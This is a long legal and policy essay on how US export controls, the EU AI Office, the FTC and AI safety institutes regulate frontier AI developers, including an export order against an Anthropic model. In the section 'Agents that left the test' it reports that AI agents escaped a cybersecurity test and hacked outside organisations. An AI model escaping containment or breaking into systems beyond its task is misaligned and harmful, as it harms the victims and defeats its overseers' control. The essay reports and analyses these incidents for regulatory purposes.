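The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy some of the original's abilities this way without stealing the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek did this to its models. If users can gradually extract the technology through the model's answers, giving them access looks more like transferring the technology.

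Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is very hard to read. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the export regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If object code isn't a deemed export even though it can be reverse engineered, a chatbot's answers presumably shouldn't be one just because they can be used for distillation. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may copy valuable abilities far more cheaply. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it would be a better reason to limit how many each customer can ask than to cut off every foreigner.

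### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had already considered remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions. In 2009 it decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations. Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that this opinion covered a limited set of facts and put most of the responsibility on the customer, who could still break the law by sending controlled data abroad.

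In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company doesn't make a deemed export of its customers' data by letting foreign staff maintain its servers. The company might still need a licence if those staff had access to other controlled technology, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The third opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) dealt with online stores where customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it, which is the closest of the three cases to what Anthropic does. As Mayer Brown reads the three opinions, remote use of software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

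These opinions are guidance, and in this case the companies would have wanted to hold the agency to them. The opinions don't formally bind BIS, which may change its position. But the department's new view contradicted one it had published for 17 years, and it appeared without explanation in a private letter, so a judge applying *Skidmore* would probably have given it little weight. However, BIS wrote the opinions about ordinary software and storage, and nobody had asked in 2014 about the danger of a service that can write working attack code.

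In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law didn't give BIS that power. It is only moderate evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change the law. Still, the bill makes it hard to argue that Congress had already accepted that BIS had this power.

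### The government's best case

The order looks more reasonable if the danger was as serious as officials believed. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials may have had classified information, but the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell who was right.

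Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, makes a good argument for acting early. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things, so restricting Fable 5 achieved little. Hoefer replies that a government can't take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean waiting too long. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

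Officials also had few milder options. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. If Anthropic did refuse to fix a serious flaw, an export order may have been the quickest legal tool available. That would explain why officials chose it, but needing a power does not give an agency the legal authority to use it.

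The 2018 act partly supports the government's position. Its stated aims include keeping items away from people who would use them to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and the act directs the president to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States. But a secret letter that gives no reasons fits badly with another of the stated aims, a transparent and predictable system. The act allows officials to use its powers only in ways that further all of its aims.

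Congress's treatment of deemed exports is much stronger evidence for the government than an argument from silence, because Congress voted for the idea. BIS had long applied it in its regulations, and in 2018 Congress wrote it into the definition of an export. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the act as codifying long-standing BIS policies. But Congress approved control over the release of "technology or source code". By 2018 BIS had also published all three cloud opinions. If Congress approved the bureau's existing practice as a whole, it arguably also approved the bureau's view that remote use isn't an export.

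Kessler also defended the process, saying that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive. This seems correct for the military-intelligence regulation, where the paragraph on individual notices doesn't mention other departments. His defence doesn't resolve the problem with the 2018 provision, which gives several departments the job of identifying emerging technologies. The government would therefore be safer relying on the regulation alone, but it would still have to justify a worldwide order under a rule about military intelligence in a few countries.

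When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department was responsible for that work and pointed to CAISI. If CAISI's assessment did support the order, it contributed to a decision that people can be imprisoned for violating. CAISI's formal powers hadn't changed, but its technical judgement mattered much more once an office with enforcement powers could act on it.

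### A customer goes to court

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows.

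Legion had a concrete injury, but the act would have made its case difficult. Congress exempted most of the department's work under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, so Legion couldn't ask a judge for the best reading of the statute in the usual way. It would probably have had to bring a constitutional claim or point to a specific statutory prohibition that made the order ultra vires.

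One of Legion's arguments might have met that test. The act bars the Secretary from using the emerging-technology provision against certain things that another law protects, including "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualified. But the bar applies only to that provision, so the government could still have relied on its military-intelligence rule.

No judge ruled on these questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once Anthropic had restored access. Continuing would have meant paying lawyers mainly for the benefit of others. Legion could have invoked the mootness exception for short-lived, recurring orders, which allowed Sloan's case to proceed in 1978. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose controls, which would have helped, but Legion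 would also have had to show that a second order was likely to affect it.

Anthropic had been willing to sue the government in other disputes. It challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and in August a judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A separate case about another Pentagon rule was still pending. Anthropic probably treated the export order differently because the order shut down its best products immediately, and an agreement with Lutnick could bring them back much sooner than a judgment. Anthropic also needed the Commerce Department's goodwill for its next release.

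### Whether one use makes a precedent

The June order has very little value as legal precedent. It produced no ruling for another court to follow, or even a passing remark to quote. One order that lasted 18 days also falls far short of the systematic, unbroken practice that Justice Frankfurter required in 1952. Lutnick withdrew the controls after BIS evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, so he neither admitted that the order was unlawful nor established that it was lawful.

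The government can't claim that Congress acquiesced, either. At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. If Congress never takes this further, a government lawyer may one day cite its inaction after 2026 as acceptance, despite these early objections.

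In practice, the order already works as a precedent. At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward for testing. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models, and that developers who stay outside the process in Executive Order 14409 are now aware of that. He was using the June letter as a warning, although testing under the executive order is supposed to be voluntary. Even a developer that expects BIS to lose in court has reason to take the warning seriously if it believes BIS could take its best model offline for a few weeks.

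No published account describes a second order of this kind against an AI developer. Officials reportedly had no plans in June to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when asked, without a licence requirement. But "is informed" letters are private, and the public knows about this one only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text. Another company might have kept quiet about one, particularly if it affected only a few customers.

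The threat of another letter may also keep the theory from being tested. If developers cooperate to avoid one, BIS won't need to send it, and nobody will have an order to challenge. If BIS does send one and settles within weeks, a lawsuit will probably end as Legion's did. Hoefer expects individual decisions like this to accumulate until they function as a rule that no one proposed. One decision isn't enough for that, but officials can use this letter as a model for the next.

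BIS could make its position easier to test by publishing a control that applied to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the export-control list, with published technical thresholds. Congress could also settle much of the dispute over access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, though officials would still have to show that a particular model is an item the export regulations cover. Congress settled the dispute over foreign takeovers with legislation in 1988, a year after Fujitsu withdrew, so no court had to decide whether the earlier pressure on the company was lawful.

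## Whether a statute prevents the problem: the European AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission

Lutnick had to use an export law against Anthropic, and CAISI has no statute at all. The European Commission's AI Office and the FTC both plainly have some statutory power over AI developers, so they are a way to check whether a clear statute gives an agency less reason to improvise. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, a long statute that the EU passed in 2024 partly with frontier models in mind. The FTC has a much older and shorter mandate, the American ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Officials at both agencies still have to decide how far their power goes.

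### The number in the Act and the numbers in the guidelines

The AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

The law presumes that a model belongs to the second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

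The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold, so companies would find it hard to check whether a model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical threshold two weeks before the duties began. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

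The Commission had some support for this in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters. Officials worked out that training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes about 10^23 operations. They also made the threshold flexible, so the law doesn't cover a chess program even at 10^24 operations but can cover an unusually versatile model below the threshold.

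The guidelines also contain a threshold that isn't in the Act. Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further, and the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes a provider with duties of its own. The Commission's indicative rule is that the company is probably a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. But the rule mostly spares small companies, and the Commission admitted that few modifications were large enough to meet it.

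So far this looks like ordinary administration, and the companies it helps have little reason to complain. Another set of guidelines, on labelling AI-generated content, is harder to defend. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem real. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidelines extend this considerably, to realistic content showing something that "could exist". A convincing video of a flood in an invented town might now need a label. That may be good policy, but it is hard to derive from the word "existing", so the Act's detailed definition did not stop the Commission from going beyond it.

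### One model near the line

Even the number in the Act leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a company in Lyon uses 9.2 × 10^24 operations to train and fine-tune a language model. The company also has an older model write a large set of practice problems, keeps the best tenth for training and discards the rest. Writing all the problems takes another 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

If the company counts all of that work, its total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If it counts only the problems it kept, the total is 9.32 × 10^24, just below. The Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. A recital adds that this includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training data that a computer produces), but it doesn't mention data the developer discards.

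Under the Commission's guidelines, the company must count the computation it used to generate all the problems, because it had to generate them all to find the best ones. Oddly, if anyone could download the problems, the company wouldn't have to count any of that computation, and its total would drop to 9.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

The company therefore has to tell the Commission about its model within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which could be before training starts. Its estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be from about 7.3 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25. The company can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk because it is far behind the best ones. This argument might well succeed, since Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold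 within months. But the company has to supply the evidence, and the heavier duties apply while it waits for an answer.

A firm in Warsaw then retrains the finished model for medical work. Under the one-third rule, the firm becomes a provider if the retraining uses more than about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Its version would also be in the systemic-risk group because the original model is.

The Lyon company could leave the discarded problems out of its count and wait to see what happens. The Commission accepts that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it also warns that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that counts differently risks a fine, so most would probably count the way the Commission wants.

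### What a developer can challenge

The Commission has four ways to add detail to the Act, and they differ in who can stop them.

| Document | Who has a say | Legal force | How a developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, such as one changing the 10^25 threshold | The Commission adopts it; Parliament or the member governments can block it | Binding | Directly, if it affects the developer without further steps; otherwise when the Commission applies it |
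| Implementing act, such as the rules for testing models | The Commission adopts it after national officials give an opinion | Binding | The same |
| Guidelines | The Commission, usually after consulting the public | None formally | Only indirectly |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it with companies and others; the AI Office and national representatives assess it | Voluntary, unless the Commission extends it to everyone by implementing act | Mainly by challenging a decision that relies on it |

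In the EU, as in the United States, a company generally can't sue over a document that has no binding legal effect. But the Court of Justice has created an indirect form of challenge that American companies mostly lack.

Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that wasn't on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The European Commission had recommended a wider approach in the 1960s. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to consider them. It also held that it could examine any act of an EU institution, binding or not, if a national judge asked it to.

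French banks used that opening in *FBF v ACPR* (2021). The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design products for ordinary customers. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would apply them. The banks' federation sued the supervisor in France's highest administrative court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice held that the federation couldn't have challenged the guidelines directly, but that the French judges could ask it whether they were valid. It then checked the guidelines against the agency's statute and upheld them.

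A European court can therefore decide that non-binding guidance exceeds the powers of the body that issued it, without treating the guidance as binding. This would have helped the landowners and utilities who fought American agencies over staff manuals, but it will help AI developers less. The French banks needed a national supervisor they could sue, whereas the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The issue could come before a national court in a private dispute, perhaps if a customer sued a developer for inadequate documentation. Otherwise a developer must wait until the Commission makes a decision against it, then challenge that decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

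Guidelines also restrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the Court held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines without a good reason. The Warsaw firm could rely on this if it stayed below one third and the Commission took action against it anyway. American cloud companies had much less protection when the Commerce Department's Anthropic order contradicted the department's old advisory opinions.

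An older rule limits how EU institutions can delegate power. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let outside bodies run a fund for scrap metal, and the steelmaker Meroni objected to what it had to pay. The Court ruled in *Meroni* (1958) that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks but not wide discretion over policy. This restricts the AI Office less than it would restrict a separate agency doing the same work, because the office is part of the Commission. The ruling also gives the Commission a reason to keep control of decisions when it hires outside experts to test a model.

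### A voluntary code with advantages for signing

The code of practice lists measures a developer can take to meet the Act's duties, and signing it is voluntary. But in its 2025 guidelines the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. It expects developers that don't sign to explain how their own measures compare with the Act's requirements, and warns that it may ask them for more information and more access to their models.

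This resembles the offer of fewer workplace inspections that an American court struck down in 1999. The important difference is that European legislators provided for the code in the Act and allowed companies to use it as evidence of compliance. The two cases would be more alike if the Commission threatened inspections to get developers to accept something the Act doesn't require.

Europe also has a large developer, Meta, that openly refused to sign the code in July 2025. If the Commission treats Meta's models much like everyone else's over the next few years, the code is voluntary in practice as well as in law. The enforcement powers have existed for only four months, so it is too early to know.

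### The powers that began in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but left these powers unchanged. The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators voted for this expansion, as critics of guidance want.

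The European Commission then wrote the detailed procedure itself, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including the weights and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. These provisions are more detailed than the Act, but they seem to be the kind of detail the Act told the Commission to supply.

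One paragraph of the regulation has a more doubtful legal basis. It lets the Commission order "interim measures" in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if there seems at first sight to be an infringement. The regulation, which came into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, cites two articles of the AI Act as its basis. One requires arrangements for testing models, and the other requires arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither obviously gives the Commission the power to keep a model off the market.

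The Commission could point to a third article, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the version legislators passed in 2024 didn't mention interim measures, while the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets expressly do. A developer could argue that legislators knew how to grant the power and chose not to.

The Commission has a precedent in *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation it was enforcing didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that a final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. Legislators wrote the power into competition law more than twenty years later. The same reasoning could persuade a court to accept emergency orders against AI models, which developers can release to millions of people in a day.

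A developer facing such an order could sue immediately and ask a judge to suspend it. It could also challenge the paragraph itself at that point, even though the normal two-month deadline for challenging the regulation has passed. That would leave it better placed than Anthropic was in June, but it could still lose more from a few weeks off the market than it gained by winning.

### Agents that left the test

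The first serious dispute over the Act's reach may concern models that weren't for sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly connected the model to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

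In October, after Commissioner Henna Virkkunen met the Commission's panel of scientific experts, the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal requests for information. Both had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings as early as that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

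The companies have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites two articles of the Act that exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

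The official's answer is sensible as policy but doesn't fit the text very well. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". An agent that breaks into Hugging Face may do harm there, but nobody is supplying it to anyone. The research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems aimed at planned trials outside the laboratory. A judge might still be reluctant to let a company benefit from its own failure to contain a test.

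The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale in some form. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to the Act's recitals, developers of systemic-risk models should manage risks throughout a model's "lifecycle". Under the 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle starts with the large initial training run, and everything the developer later makes from that run counts as the same model.

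Suppose a developer releases a model in May, trains it further and tests the new version in July. On the Commission's reading, the July version is still the model that went on the market in May, so the exemption no longer applies. If the July model comes from a separate training run and nobody outside the company has used it, the exemption should still apply. The outcome could therefore depend on a definition that the Commission put in non-binding guidelines a year before the incidents.

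A developer could contest this definition in formal proceedings. It would receive the Commission's preliminary findings, have at least 21 days to respond, see much of the evidence, and be able to challenge a fine in court. The statute hasn't stopped officials from reading their powers broadly, but it gives a company a better chance to contest that reading than Anthropic had when it received Lutnick's letter.

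### How the FTC built rules out of settlements

The FTC's statute gives companies much less detail. Congress banned unfair or deceptive practices in 1938 and left the FTC to work out what they were. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said an unfair practice must cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote a version of this test into the statute in 1994. In a 1983 statement, the FTC said a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Congress never enacted the deception test, but the FTC and courts still use it.

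The FTC mostly applies these tests through settlements. It drafts a complaint, and the company agrees to an order, usually without admitting that it broke the law. These orders often last 20 years and may require regular outside audits. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks an order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

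Formally, a settlement binds only the company that signed it. Congress allowed the FTC to fine companies that knowingly do what it has already found unlawful in another company's case, but not if that finding came from a settlement. Lawyers study the settlements anyway, because they show what the FTC is likely to object to next. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, 2014) argues that businesses treat them much like a body of judges' decisions.

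Judges have been more sceptical. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the FTC could sue the hotel company Wyndham over weak data security, but accepted Wyndham's point that earlier settlements were of little use for working out exactly what the law required. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonable" security programme. The court found the order too vague to enforce, although other companies had been signing similar ones for years. LabMD had stopped operating by then, so like Sloan and Tucker it had less to fear from its regulator than most.

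A settlement can also stop being a reliable guide to FTC policy when the agency's leadership changes. In a 2024 settlement, the FTC made the AI company Rytr stop selling a tool that could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, after the White House's AI plan called for a review of such orders, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. A company that had avoided similar products because of the order would have been following a policy that lasted about a year.

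Some critics of regulation would prefer more guidance from the FTC. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025), a think tank's submission to the White House, insists that the communications regulator has no general authority over AI, but it asks the FTC to publish a policy statement on unfair and deceptive AI practices. Companies could then see the FTC's position before it took enforcement action against one of them.

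### The FTC investigations and the September accord

The FTC didn't need a new statute to investigate frontier AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

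The FTC clearly has the power to demand evidence, and courts rarely refuse to enforce its demands. Applying the statute to the summer's hacking incidents would be harder. The FTC could call them unfair if they caused consumers substantial harm, but the direct victims were organisations, and the agents' own users may have lost nothing. A deception case would be simpler. If a developer had falsely told customers that its tests were sealed off from the internet, the FTC could sue over that statement without having to decide how anyone should test an AI model.

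The same reasoning could give legal force to a document that currently has none. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. According to the National Law Review, it calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that reads the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

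The FTC has turned voluntary commitments into enforceable ones before. From 2000, American companies could choose to join Safe Harbor, which let them bring personal data from Europe if they followed a set of privacy principles. A company that claimed to follow the principles but didn't could face an FTC complaint for deception. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of this, among other things, over its social network Buzz. Google settled and accepted 20 years of privacy audits.

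The accord could follow the same path. Suppose a signatory tells business customers that an independent auditor tests its safeguards, when the auditor has only read a summary the company wrote. The FTC could call the statement deceptive. The company would probably settle and agree to proper audits, and any later breach could bring fines. The FTC couldn't easily get refunds for the company's customers, because the Supreme Court's 2021 *AMG Capital* decision took away its quickest way to get them.

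A case based on the signature alone would be much weaker. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, and the FTC would have to show that customers cared about the promise. Signatories face the most risk from what they write afterwards in advertisements, contracts and safety reports. But a company could avoid making detailed claims about its audits, which would leave the public knowing even less.

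The accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test. If the FTC settled a case like the one above, its lawyers would have to put some definition in the order, and the other signatories would probably copy it. A definition that no legislator had voted on could become the industry's standard, even though the FTC had acted under a statute. The accord does suggest that it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Congress could use such a law to settle the definition before the FTC did.

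### Who may redefine a frontier model

A regulator that can change a definition can expand its reach without claiming any new power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can replace the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also place an individual model in the systemic-risk group after weighing criteria such as the model's size, abilities and number of users.

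California gives its officials less freedom. SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the computing threshold from 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the agency still couldn't have changed a separate requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train.

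The Commission has been slow to use its greater freedom. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and the consolidated Act of 27 July still had the original number. Meanwhile, the AI Office's job grows without any change to the rules, because more models cross the fixed threshold each year.

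American federal agencies might not be much faster, since they normally need notice and comment to change a binding definition. Congress can make this easier by giving an agency open-ended power to define a term. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

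California's approach protects developers from an ambitious regulator, but it could leave some dangerous models uncovered. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build such a model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The European Commission could designate that model on its own authority, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. California officials would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

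## What powers and limits to give frontier AI bodies

Unlike California's officials, CAISI has no statute to enforce, and some people worry much more that it has too little power than that it will take too much. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary system can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless company or one that a foreign adversary controls. The companies that cooperate today could also stop cooperating.

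This worry can be consistent with the fear of unexamined power, because one part of the government can have too much power while another has too little. That may have been the case in June 2026, when officials in the White House and at the top of the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline and delayed GPT-5.6, while the people at CAISI who tested the models had little say.

### CAISI's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI, and the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. The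 director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists other setbacks. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website about CAISI's newest testing agreements, without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI was also short of money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brought the total to about $15 million.

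CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before Lutnick's letter, but Transformer concluded that the test results had little influence on what happened. Outsiders can't easily check this. When a House committee asked in July who had analysed the risks, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, pointed to CAISI. Both accounts could be right, because officials can act without waiting for a test and still cite it afterwards.

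### Britain's better-funded institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI may have privately reported weaknesses that the companies could not or chose not to publish.

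The institute can't compel a developer to do anything either. Its influence comes partly from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises regulators that do have legal powers. A minister who distrusted the institute could presumably end much of this influence as quickly as the White House removed Burns.

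Ministers set up the institute without an act of Parliament, relying on an old view of what governments may do. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief drafter of legislation, advised that a minister may do whatever the Crown may do unless a statute prevents it. Lawyers later expanded this into the "Ram doctrine", the claim that ministers may do anything an ordinary person may do. An ordinary person may hire researchers, ask OpenAI for early access to a model and write a report about it, so on this view the institute may too. It can't demand access, because that requires legal authority it doesn't have.

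The comparison is weak because a company that turns down a government body may worry about its next government contract, a worry it wouldn't have if it turned down an ordinary person. The same reasoning has also supported much more intrusive conduct. In *Malone* (1979), an English judge held that the police could have an antique dealer's phone tapped because no law forbade it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in 1984, and Parliament passed a law on phone tapping the next year.

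In 2013 a House of Lords committee called the "Ram doctrine" an inaccurate description of the law and recommended that people stop using the phrase. Ministers have some powers that no statute gives them, but they must use them for public purposes and can't contradict a statute or override people's legal rights.

British courts can still review a body that has no statute behind it. In the 1980s the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers under a code it had written itself, with no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it judged. But a company that defied it could lose its place on the stock exchange, and the Bank of England and the government supported its rulings. In *Datafin* (1987), the company Datafin was bidding for a printing business and complained that the Panel had wrongly cleared a rival bidder. The appeal judges decided that they could review the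 Panel because of the public power it held in practice, but ruled against Datafin on the facts.

Informal requests that no company dares refuse can escape review under the American test of final action, so the *Datafin* approach suits them better. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so a British court could review it even without *Datafin*. The ruling would matter more if ministers began to rely on private companies to test models.

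A developer whose launch is delayed shouldn't expect a challenge under *Datafin* to lift the delay. Donaldson thought courts should normally let the Panel's decisions stand during a bid and correct its mistakes for future cases, because markets need quick answers. A judge might well take the same view of an AI release. Parliament put the Panel on a statutory footing in 2006.

### Six proposals for the United States

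None of the main American proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | What it would make mandatory | What it leaves to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved in committee in June; waiting for a House vote | Nothing for developers | Which AI systems it covers; whether to publish test results |
| Great American AI Act | Draft from June, never introduced; its sponsors are pursuing parts of it separately | Risk plans, incident reports and licensed auditors for large developers | Licensing of auditors; voluntary technical standards |
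| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee since July; its sponsors are rewriting it | Risk plans, audits, incident reports; obeying emergency orders | Minimum content of risk plans; rules for auditors; which changes to a model need a new report |
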